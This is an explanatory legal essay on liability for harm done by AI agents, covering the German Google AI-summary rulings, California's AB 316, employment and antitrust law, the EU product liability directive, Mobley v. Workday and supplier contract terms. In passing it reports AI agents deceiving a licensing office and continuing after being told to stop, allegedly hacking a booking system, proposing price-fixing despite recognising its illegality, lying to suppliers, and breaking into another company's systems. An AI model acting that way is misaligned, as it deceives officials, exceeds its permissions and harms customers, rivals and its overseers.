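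A regional court in Munich applied similar reasoning to Google on 28 May 2026. Google's search engine shows AI-written summaries above its links. Two related publishing companies complained that the summaries described them as known for dubious practices and linked them to firms that ran subscription traps. The companies had no connection with those firms. Under German law, search engines had long had to act only after somebody notified them of an obvious violation.

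The court held in LG München I (2026) that this leniency did not cover the summaries, which were Google's own statements. They answered the user's question in new words and with their own structure, and above all, they contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages. The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over the disputed claims, because the owners had not made them. If Google was not responsible either, the publishers might have had nobody to sue.

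Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that users' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would be of little use. The judges in Hamm rejected the same argument because they thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its patients had distrusted it.

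Neither ruling awarded damages to anyone misled or defamed. The Munich court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under German law, such an order does not require fault, but a claim for damages generally does. The publishers had complained to Google on 2 February, and a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after such a complaint, but it did not have to decide the point. If Mona told customers that a rival café had failed a hygiene inspection, the rival could use the ruling to stop the statement, but would probably have to prove carelessness to recover its lost sales.

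The ruling is also provisional. Google announced that it planned to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Google described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors". It had a month to file, but TCI Law could not establish in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* whether it had done so. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and their decision was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

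Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German courts converging and also cites rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. The Frankfurt case supports this only in part. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court accepted that Google could be liable in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

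In *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders draw a much broader rule from the Munich ruling. They argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible for what its human writers publish and for contracts its human agents sign, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If businesses could avoid this liability by using AI, they would have a reason to replace careful professionals with cheaper, less accurate software.

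The point about incentives is good, and the numbers for the human and AI managers show how it could work in a café. But the examples involve different rules. A doctor is liable for a wrong diagnosis only if it falls below the standard of a competent doctor. A court that treated an AI agent like a doctor would therefore still have to decide how good its advice should have been. The Munich judges had to decide only whose statement it was and whether it was lawful.

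Schneier also warns that the ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries, which tests found to contain mistakes about 10% of the time. If every one of Google's more than five trillion searches a year produced a summary, about 16,000 summaries a second would contain mistakes. The number of possible claims is far smaller, because not every search produces a summary and most mistakes defame nobody. A café's agent speaks to a few dozen people a day, so the café's owner could more easily check what it says about rivals or allergies.

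### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316) has barred one defense in lawsuits alleging that AI caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text on FindLaw.

The defendant keeps every other defence. It can present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

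If the allergy case happened in San Francisco, the owner could not defend itself by saying that the agent had made up the answer on its own. It could still argue that the customer had reacted to something else, or that the bakery had left almonds off its list of ingredients. The second argument could reduce what the owner pays. Suppose the customer has $10,000 in hospital bills, and a jury values the pain and suffering at $20,000 and finds the owner 30% at fault and the bakery 70%. Under California's rules for negligence, the customer can collect the whole $10,000 from the owner, but only 30% of the $20,000, or $6,000. The owner would owe $16,000 instead of $30,000, and could try to recover part of the hospital bills from the bakery.

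*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had won with the defence that AB 316 removes. It gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. The law therefore does not make owners strictly or vicariously liable. Its main effect is to stop defendants from using the agent's independence as a complete excuse.

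Two opponents, the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation or to somebody else's fault. The final text expressly protects such evidence, but this creates a new difficulty. A defendant is barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and may use the same logs to support both arguments. Courts will have to ask what the owner should have expected from an agent with that much freedom. They should also reject any attempt to assign a share of the fault to the agent, because that would bring back the banned defence in another form.

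### Pay, discrimination and dismissal

Employment law leaves less room for such arguments, because most of its duties fall directly on the employer. An employer must pay the minimum wage even if it made an honest mistake. Suppose someone had taken the security job that Claudius offered for $10 an hour and worked 100 hours. At California's statewide minimum for 2025, $16.50, the shop would have owed another $650. The worker could normally have claimed a further $650 in damages, unless the shop proved that it had acted in good faith and with reasonable grounds to think the pay was lawful. An employer that never checked what its agent was offering would find that hard to prove.

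American federal law requires employers to pay for work they know about or should know about. If an agent asks a barista to answer messages on a Sunday, the owner may not have read them, but it could have, and its own system made the request. EU law generally requires 11 hours of rest in every 24, so a barista who closed a café at 8 p.m. could not normally return for a delivery at 5 a.m. Mona's missed deadline would be a poor reason for an exception.

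A claim that an employer deliberately rejected women requires proof of a discriminatory reason, a test that is hard to apply to a language model. But American and European law also restrict neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification, and a claim on that ground doesn't require proof of what the agent intended. Suppose a café chain's agent prefers applicants who can work any shift, and as a result shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. The women's success rate is 60% of the men's, and American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The employer would then have to show that the job really required such availability.

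A single café hires too few people for such percentages to mean much, so a rejected applicant may have to rely on other evidence, such as the agent's notes on each candidate. The main federal law against job discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 workers, while California's law covers those with at least five.

The dismissal at Andon Market shows why those records matter. American employers can generally dismiss a worker for a poor reason or none, but not for an illegal one such as race. If an agent forgave one employee's repeated lateness and dismissed another for being late three times, the second employee could use the difference as evidence of discrimination. The employer might answer that the agent had lost the attendance rules for several months. If true, this might defeat a claim of deliberate discrimination, but proving it would be embarrassing for the employer. Swedish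 law is stricter and normally requires objective grounds for dismissing a permanent employee. An agent's recommendation would not supply those grounds unless the employer could prove the facts behind it.

### Price fixing and false statements to officials

An owner can also be liable to the state, even when the agent disobeyed the owner. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels under the Sherman Act. Businesses in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers who contributed to a fund for attracting conventions. Hilton's managers had told the buyer at its hotel there not to take part, but the buyer threatened to stop dealing with a supplier who had not paid. The court held that a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, even when they disobey instructions.

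An agent that fixes prices with a rival, as several did in simulations, differs from Hilton's buyer only in not being a person. Suppose the agents of two cafés email each other and agree to charge $5 for a latte. If a court treats each agent as its owner's tool, the emails count as the owners' messages and could amount to an illegal agreement. Customers who overpaid by 50 cents on 1,000 lattes would have lost $500, and under American law they could claim three times that amount. If the agents had only followed each other's prices, without exchanging promises, there might be no agreement to prosecute.

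EU competition law gives a business that rents its agent a possible defence. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company is not automatically responsible when its independent contractor colludes with the company's rivals. The company is responsible if it controlled the contractor, knew of the collusion, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A bakery might argue that the software company running its purchasing agent is such a contractor. That argument would be weak if the bakery had told the agent to maximise profit and the software company had warned the bakery about cartels.

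False statements to officials are harder to attribute to a company. Mona's emails to the licensing department misled officials about who was writing. In the United States, the main federal false-statement offence applies only to someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". A prosecutor there can normally use an employee's knowledge against the company, but no employee of Andon Labs knew about the first email before Mona sent it. English law can attribute an economic crime to a company through a senior manager, but the senior manager has to be an individual, so an AI agent would not qualify even if it held that role.

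### Offences that require intent

The same difficulty arises with any offence that depends on a state of mind. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A person who did that deliberately could be guilty of a computer crime. But the user may have wanted only a place in the class, and the agent cannot stand trial, so if the offence requires a guilty mind, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

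The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense but create risks on behalf of the people and companies that design, deploy and use them. They conclude that the law should judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards and hold those people and companies to the same standards. A court could presume that an agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability.

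American defamation law makes it hard for public figures to sue over false statements, because people might otherwise be afraid to discuss public issues. Ayres and Balkin see less reason to protect a program's output in this way, since a program has no such fear, and they compare the output to a defective product. The Munich court similarly gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

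An objective standard works whether or not an agent's reasoning amounts to intention, so the objection that some agents do appear to have intentions does little to weaken the proposal. In its simulated business, Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could be illegal and then proposed similar arrangements. A prosecutor might say that this would be enough to show intent in a human. With an objective standard, the court also doesn't have to decide whether a model's written reasoning accurately explains why it acted.

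Objective standards suit compensation and regulatory penalties better than serious crimes. Requiring a careless café owner to compensate people is normal, but sending the owner to prison for an offence that the agent "intended" would punish the owner for the agent's presumed state of mind. Similarly, under American price-fixing law, a customer can claim damages without proving that the companies intended to restrain competition, but a criminal conviction normally requires proof of intent.

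When Mona emailed the licensing department a second time, Andon Labs already knew that Mona had used one employee's name, and had told Mona to stop. A regulator applying an objective standard could ask whether a reasonable owner would also have blocked Mona from writing to that office without approval. If a prosecutor had to prove intent, the instruction to stop would be evidence in the company's favour.

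## When the developer or operator can be made to pay

An injured customer can sometimes claim from the operator and the developer as well as from the café, and those companies often have more money. The café's owner may also want to sue them, to recover what the café paid the customer or because the agent wasted the café's money. The customer usually has the better claim, because courts and legislators developed product liability to protect people from dangerous products, not businesses from bad purchases.

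### Product, defect, causation and damage

A product liability claim needs no proof of carelessness, but the claimant must show that the item was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused damage of a kind the law covers.

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) states that software is a product, which the 1985 rules it replaces left unclear. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

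Suppose the egg-sandwich poisoning happens in 2027 at a Stockholm café that rents its agent from a software company, which built the agent on another firm's model. The café is liable as the maker of the sandwich, but the customer could also argue that the agent was a defective product because it told the barista to keep selling old sandwiches.

The agent is a product even if the café uses it over the internet, and the software company is its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns businesses that sell agents that a company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on somebody else's agent. The AI model is a component, so its developer is also liable if the model made the agent defective. The customer can then collect the full amount from either company. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from whoever imported the model or from the developer's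 authorised representative in the EU.

A developer that gives its model away outside any commercial activity is not liable. A software company that builds such a model into a paid agent is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own software.

The software company might object that the agent only gave the barista information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the older rules. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

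The customer could reply that the fault lay in software that ignored a safety limit, not in the wording of a message. This argument gets stronger the more the agent does by itself. For example, nobody could call it advice if the agent controlled the fridge and raised the temperature to save electricity.

A product is defective under the European Union's directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An agent is not defective just because it does its job badly, for example by ordering useless canned tomatoes. It has to endanger people, as an agent that keeps unsafe food on sale does. The software company could not avoid liability just by warning users that AI makes mistakes. It also could not rely on the agent's unpredictability, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a customer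 can't prove a defect merely by showing that a newer model would have thrown the unsafe food away.

A court would also consider what uses of the agent the software company could reasonably have expected. Suppose the company sold it only for ordering supplies and the café put it in charge of food safety. If that change created a new hazard the company had not foreseen in its risk assessment, the café might count as the manufacturer of the altered agent.

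The barista sold the sandwich and the café could have checked it, but neither fact reduces what the software company owes the customer. Only the customer's own fault can reduce it, for example if the customer noticed a bad smell and ate the sandwich anyway. The directive covers personal injury and the resulting financial losses, including lost wages. The customer can also claim for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

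### Getting the evidence

The customer may have the agent's message to the barista and a laboratory result but know nothing about how the agent reached its decision. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The software company might have to hand over the agent's logs, its test results and earlier complaints, in a form a non-specialist can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

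The court must presume that the agent was defective if the software company does not comply, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Missing logs can also count against the company if the law required the agent to keep them.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the customer to prove the defect or the causal link. The customer must still show that the disputed point is likely, but does not have to explain how the model works. The directive's examples of complexity include the link between a food and an illness, so the rule might also help the customer in a claim against the café.

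The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the café had entered the wrong use-by date. The disclosure rule lets each side obtain evidence from the other, but not from companies outside the lawsuit. A customer who sues only the software company may have to rely on other national rules to obtain the developer's test results, or sue the developer too.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for some products. It would be hard to argue this about an agent's forgetting, because there are published accounts of agents that forgot orders and workplace rules. A manufacturer of ordinary goods can also argue that the defect appeared only after the sale, but that argument fails if the defect came from an update the manufacturer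 controlled. A software company that switches its agent to a worse model would therefore remain liable.

### When and where the new rules apply

Mona started work in April 2026, so the 1985 rules still apply to it. A major change to its software after 9 December could bring it under the new rules, but only if the change counts as a "substantial modification", and a routine upgrade might not qualify.

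The start date matters for any company that both builds and uses an agent, as Andon Labs does. The European Union's definition of a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use. If such a company opened a new café in 2027, a customer injured by the agent could sue it without proving carelessness. A business may not be vicariously liable for software's mistakes as it would be for a manager's, and the rule would close part of that gap. The customer would still need to prove a defect, and the rule would not help a supplier who had only lost money.

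EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December. The Dutch parliament has passed its act, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *More parties liable for defective products*. The Swedish Government's *En ny produktansvarslag* proposes a law that would extend liability to standalone software and make it easier for injured people to prove their claims. The German government's bill, published as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), also covers software and AI, according to the law firm McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*. Both laws would take effect on 9 December. Denmark was still consulting on a draft in early 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

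An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a customer in a country that missed the deadline would have to sue under the old national law. The courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

### The café's own losses under the directive

The café can't use these rules to recover the cost of its spoiled stock. Article 5 of the European Union's directive gives the right to compensation to natural persons (human beings), and a café is usually a company. Article 6 also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so even a baker who trades in their own name couldn't recover the cost of flour bought for the bakery.

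If an agent left that baker's oven on overnight and caused a fire, the baker could claim for the furniture in the flat upstairs, but not for the oven or the flour. The baker could also claim for a van used for both deliveries and family trips. But the directive excludes any data used for professional purposes, even if the baker also used it privately.

Another reason the directive doesn't cover the canned tomatoes is that nothing happened to them. The café suffered pure economic loss, which cannot trigger liability under the directive. A supplier who cut its price because an agent lied has also suffered pure economic loss.

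The café might still recover money it paid to the poisoned customer. If the agent was defective, its makers are liable for the illness along with the café, which made the sandwich. Under national law, a company that compensates the victim can seek a contribution from the others. Suppose the café pays the customer 10,000 kronor and a court finds the software company 40% responsible. The café could then recover 4,000 kronor, unless its contract with the software company prevented this. The contract could not reduce what the customer was owed.

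### The American rule on economic loss

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects claimants to argue that an agent was badly designed, for example because it could take high-stakes actions without human approval. A court would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. Claimants could also argue that the supplier failed to warn businesses about the agent's limitations.

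American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. A customer with a nut allergy would therefore do better to base a claim on the agent's lack of a safeguard than on what the agent said.

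The economic loss rule generally prevents a business that has lost only money from recovering it in tort. The leading case is *East River v. Transamerica Delaval*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1986 under maritime law. Faulty turbines on supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The court held that a manufacturer has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself. It left such losses to contract law because a commercial buyer can negotiate a warranty or pay less for a product without one. Many state courts have adopted the same approach.

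This reasoning applies well to an agent that buys the wrong tomatoes. The café has paid for software that did its job badly, and the parties could have decided in the contract who would bear that risk. The reasoning is less convincing for a small café that had to accept the supplier's standard terms, although the rule does not generally depend on bargaining power.

The rule has exceptions. In California, a business can sometimes recover lost profits from a careless company if the two had a special relationship. In 1979, the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim by an airport restaurant that lost business because a contractor took too long to renovate it. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, who was working for the landlord. A café owner suing a developer without having a contract with it might compare the café to that restaurant. But the contractor was working on one identifiable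 restaurant, while the developer may have millions of users and know nothing about the café.

Physical damage to other property usually falls outside the economic loss rule. If an agent switched off the fridge, the café could argue that a defective product had ruined its milk. Some states apply the rule more strictly. In 1992, Michigan's Supreme Court rejected tort claims by dairy farmers who said a faulty milking system had harmed their cows. The court said the farmers had bought the system for business and contract law covered the risk.

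The table compares claims against the companies that supplied the agent.

| Loss | EU directive | American tort law |
|---|---|---|
| A customer falls ill after the agent keeps old sandwiches on sale | Covered if the agent was defective and caused the illness | Possible, through product liability or negligence |
| The agent switches off the fridge and spoils the café's milk | Excluded, because the milk is professional property | Possible in many states |
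| The agent buys tomatoes that the café can't use | Excluded as pure economic loss | Usually barred |
| A supplier cuts its price because the agent lied | Excluded as pure economic loss | Usually barred in ordinary negligence, but a claim for a false statement may be possible |

### Proving that a developer was careless

Where product liability does not apply, an injured customer has to prove negligence, which means identifying something that a reasonable developer would have done differently. This is difficult because a developer makes thousands of decisions about training data, methods and tests, and no single line of code makes the agent give a wrong answer.

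In August 2026 Axios noted that norms for reasonable AI safety practice were still emerging, which makes negligence hard to prove. The law professor Ryan Calo thought that negligence law could still push companies towards better testing, as it had in computer security. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the standard to rise as the industry matures, so conduct that courts accept today might later count as careless. This may not help the first customers to be harmed, because their cases may come before any clear standard exists.

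Causation can be as hard to prove as carelessness. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 20,000 allergy questions. Its developer tested it on 1,000 questions, and an injured customer argues that a careful developer would have used 10,000. If the errors occur independently, the chance that 10,000 tests would reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 39%.

The extra tests would probably have found nothing, so a court that requires the customer to show that the testing failure more likely than not caused the injury would reject the claim. It would take about 13,900 tests to make finding the fault more likely than not, and the customer would also have to show that the developer would have fixed it.

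The customer has a better case if a precaution, such as sending every allergy question to a barista, would have worked without anyone finding the error first. The operator can normally add that rule more easily than the developer, so negligence may be easier to prove against the operator.

The customer's case is also stronger if the developer knew about a fault and released the model anyway. Published tests such as those by Andon Labs can be evidence that it knew. A developer that skips such tests would know less about its model's faults, but a court could treat skipping them as careless in itself, at least where other developers routinely run them.

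Anat Lior, the other law professor whom Axios interviewed, said that the leading AI developers were often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The argument for holding the developer primarily responsible is persuasive when the harm comes from a habit the model learned in training, such as inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance, but less persuasive when the café never gave the agent a list of ingredients.

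### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law can also apply to an agent's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

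Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. Federal discrimination laws, however, define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, as the law firm Seyfarth explains, the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley pursue the theory that it was an agent of the employers. Mobley alleged that those employers had let Workday decide whom to reject, a traditional part of hiring that a company selling spreadsheet software does not take on.

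In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claim together. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not let applicants challenge neutral practices that disadvantage older people. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but neither covers California. In March, Mobley filed a third amended complaint, which *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites.

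In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. According to the law firm FMG Law, the ruling let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use gaps in employment as a proxy for illness. These rulings decide only whether the claims may continue, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against Mobley.

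If the theory succeeds, the women the café chain's agent rejected because they could not work every shift could sue the software company as well as the chain, provided the software company had taken over part of the hiring decision. The EU's new product liability directive would not help them, because it does not count discrimination alone as damage.

The theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not let the café recover money spent on napkins. It might also encourage suppliers to describe their agents as advisers and leave every formal decision to the customer. A court should then look at what happened in practice. If managers rejected everyone the agent ranked low, the agent was doing the selecting, even if the contract described it as an adviser.

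### The withdrawn EU directive and the bills in Congress

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence easier to prove by letting courts, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

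The European Parliament argued about the decision in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. The Commission defended the withdrawal, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had also been saying that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

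The AI Act mainly lets regulators impose duties and fines, so it does little for somebody who wants compensation. But some arguments for reviving the directive rely on harms that the new product liability rules already cover. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," but those rules already treat software that injures somebody much like an exploding charger.

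Van Sparrentak's call for liability during development and testing addresses a more plausible gap, because the product rules apply only once a product is on the market or in service. Much of the concern follows incidents in 2026 in which developers were running their own agents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The withdrawn directive might have helped businesses as well as individuals, since it covered negligence claims under national law. But it would not have changed which losses those laws compensate, so it would not have helped a café with useless tomatoes in a country that does not allow negligence claims for pure economic loss.

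In the US Congress, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or a failure to warn. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. Congress had passed neither bill by August 2026. That month, Axios described the Take It Down Act, a law about intimate images, as the main federal AI law enacted so far.

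Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that there was "complete political gridlock in Washington" and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could address much of the problem. Customers who have been injured or misled can reasonably hope so, but those laws offer much less to a business whose agent has only wasted its money.

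## How supply contracts divide the loss

A café that can't sue in tort over useless tomatoes has to rely on the contract under which it got its agent. There are usually at least two contracts. The bakery that rents a purchasing agent has one with the software company, which has another with the model's developer. The bakery isn't a party to the second, so if the model caused a bad order, the bakery has to claim from the software company, which can then try to claim from the developer.

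Suppliers generally write both contracts as standard terms. To recover its own loss, the bakery has to show that the supplier broke a promise and that the contract doesn't exclude that kind of loss. A liability cap then limits how much the bakery can recover. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss, can lift the cap for certain claims.

### What suppliers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer its models and their outputs "as is", without any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. They also exclude promises that the law might otherwise add, such as a promise that a product is fit for the customer's purpose. A software company whose agent bought the wrong tomatoes would therefore struggle to find a promise that Anthropic had broken. The terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas,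 a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of its agreement with business customers, promised slightly more. It warranted that OpenAI's services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated that an agent always asked before buying, a customer could have complained when it didn't ask. But OpenAI did not warrant that the agent would make sensible purchases.

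The software company can promise the bakery more than the developer promised the software company. For example, it could agree that the agent will hold any order more than twice the usual size until a person approves it. If the agent then ordered 6,000 napkins without approval, the software company would have broken a specific promise, and the bakery would not have to argue about how good an AI agent's judgment should be. The promise needs to be in the contract. Anthropic's terms, like many others, state that they are the whole agreement, which makes it harder to rely on an advertisement or a sales call.

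### Responsibility for outputs and actions

Under Anthropic's terms, customers must decide whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. The terms have no separate rule for agents, so an order that an agent writes is presumably an output like any other. Customers also owe the fees their accounts incur, so Andon Labs would normally have to pay for Luna's computing even if Luna had used half of it on pointless emails.

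OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions that "dots and related agentic features" take on their behalf, including purchases. Under these terms, Geoffrey Fowler would probably not have got a refund for the eggs. Customers must also set appropriate limits, review actions and communications, and monitor their accounts. If something goes wrong with a payment, they must promptly contact the bank or payment provider.

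Such clauses weaken a claim against the supplier and can put the customer in breach. If a café let an agent shop for weeks without looking at its orders, the supplier could argue that the café had failed to supervise the agent and caused its own loss. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects suppliers to make human oversight a condition of their contracts. That condition is reasonable for a tool that drafts orders, but harder to justify if the supplier advertises an agent that can run a shop alone, because the customer is paying to avoid the work that the contract requires.

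### Excluded losses and caps

Anthropic's terms exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits, revenue, data and anticipated savings. They also exclude the cost of buying substitute goods or services. Savings are a large part of what an owner hopes to get from an agent, so excluding them rules out one of the most natural claims over a bad one. OpenAI's current agreement, in force since 1 January 2026, also excludes indirect and consequential damages for both sides, as ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows.

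It is less clear whether excluding "consequential loss" also excludes the price of a bad order. The distinction between direct and consequential loss comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The mill could not run without a crankshaft, but the court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that there was no spare. English courts have traditionally read "consequential loss" as meaning only losses that depend on special circumstances, such as the lack of a spare. Wasting money on stock is an obvious result of a faulty purchasing agent, so they might treat it as direct loss. American courts often treat only the missing value of the service itself as direct loss, so there the exclusion could cover the wasted stock.

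Anthropic limits any remaining liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies even to negligence and to losses that Anthropic could have foreseen. The only stated exception is for indemnities. OpenAI's earlier terms set the cap at the same amount. OpenAI's current agreement lists exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's duty to pay, according to ConductAtlas.

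Some contracts cap liability at a fixed amount, regardless of fees. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limit the company's total liability to $1,000, however much a merchant loses.

The business-software company Linear, which sells AI coding sessions, changed its terms for existing customers from 11 July 2026. Its liability caps used to protect only Linear but now protect customers as well, according to its *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026). This helps customers, though perhaps only a little in the case of a café, which is much more likely to lose money because of its supplier than to cause its supplier a loss.

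### What indemnities cover

The usual indemnity covers intellectual property claims. If somebody sues an Anthropic customer claiming that an output infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, and the 12-month cap does not apply. OpenAI gives similar protection to businesses that build on its models. Google announced an indemnity in 2023 for its cloud customers' AI-generated content, and in 2026 Linear added one for intellectual property claims about its service.

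None of these indemnities covers the loss from a bad order. A wholesaler demanding payment for napkins is not alleging infringement, and when stock spoils in the café's own fridge, no outsider is making a claim. The indemnities would not cover a poisoned customer's claim either.

Even intellectual property claims can fall outside the suppliers' indemnities. Anthropic excludes claims arising from the combination of its service with other companies' technology, and an agent usually combines a model with other companies' tools. OpenAI excludes customers who ignored relevant safety features, and offers no indemnity for services in a test phase.

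AI suppliers have a good reason to cover copyright claims against their customers, because the developer chose the training data and a customer can't inspect it. The same reasoning would support an indemnity for losses caused by habits that a model learned in training, such as lying to the customer's own suppliers, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms don't include one.

Customers also indemnify their AI suppliers, so a supplier sued by an outsider may be able to pass the loss to its customer. Suppose the customer with food poisoning sues Anthropic over its model's instruction to the barista to keep selling old sandwiches. The software company that bought access to the model must defend Anthropic against claims related to the software company's inputs or its violations of the usage policy. Everything an agent does is a response to some input, so Anthropic could argue that the software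 company has to pay. A court might read the clause more narrowly, and the clause does not apply to the extent that Anthropic's own violation of law caused the claim. Under OpenAI's earlier, broader terms, customers had to cover claims related to any application they had built.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that businesses ask suppliers for an indemnity against harm from an agent's unauthorised actions or malfunctions. A supermarket chain might get one, but a café that pays €500 a month will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

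### A loss of €40,000

Suppose the bakery pays the software company €6,000 a year. Their contract excludes lost profits, caps other claims at 12 months' fees and includes an uncapped indemnity for copyright claims. The table shows three ways the agent could cost the bakery €40,000. The first two rows assume the bakery can prove the software company broke a promise.

| What happens | Clause that applies | Bakery recovers | Bakery bears |
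|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels the flour deliveries, and the bakery closes and loses €40,000 in profit | Exclusion | €0 | €40,000 |
| The agent orders €40,000 of misprinted boxes that the bakery can't use or return | Cap, if this is a direct loss | €6,000 | €34,000 |
| The agent copies a cookbook into the bakery's leaflets, and a court awards the publisher €40,000 | Copyright indemnity | €40,000 | €0 |

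When a loss includes both lost profit and other costs, the exclusion for lost profit applies before the cap. If €36,000 of the loss was profit and €4,000 was wasted flour, the bakery would recover €4,000. New customers get less protection because the cap is the amount they have paid. A bakery that had used the agent for three months would have paid only €1,500, so it could recover no more than that. Legal fees could also use up much of a €6,000 claim.

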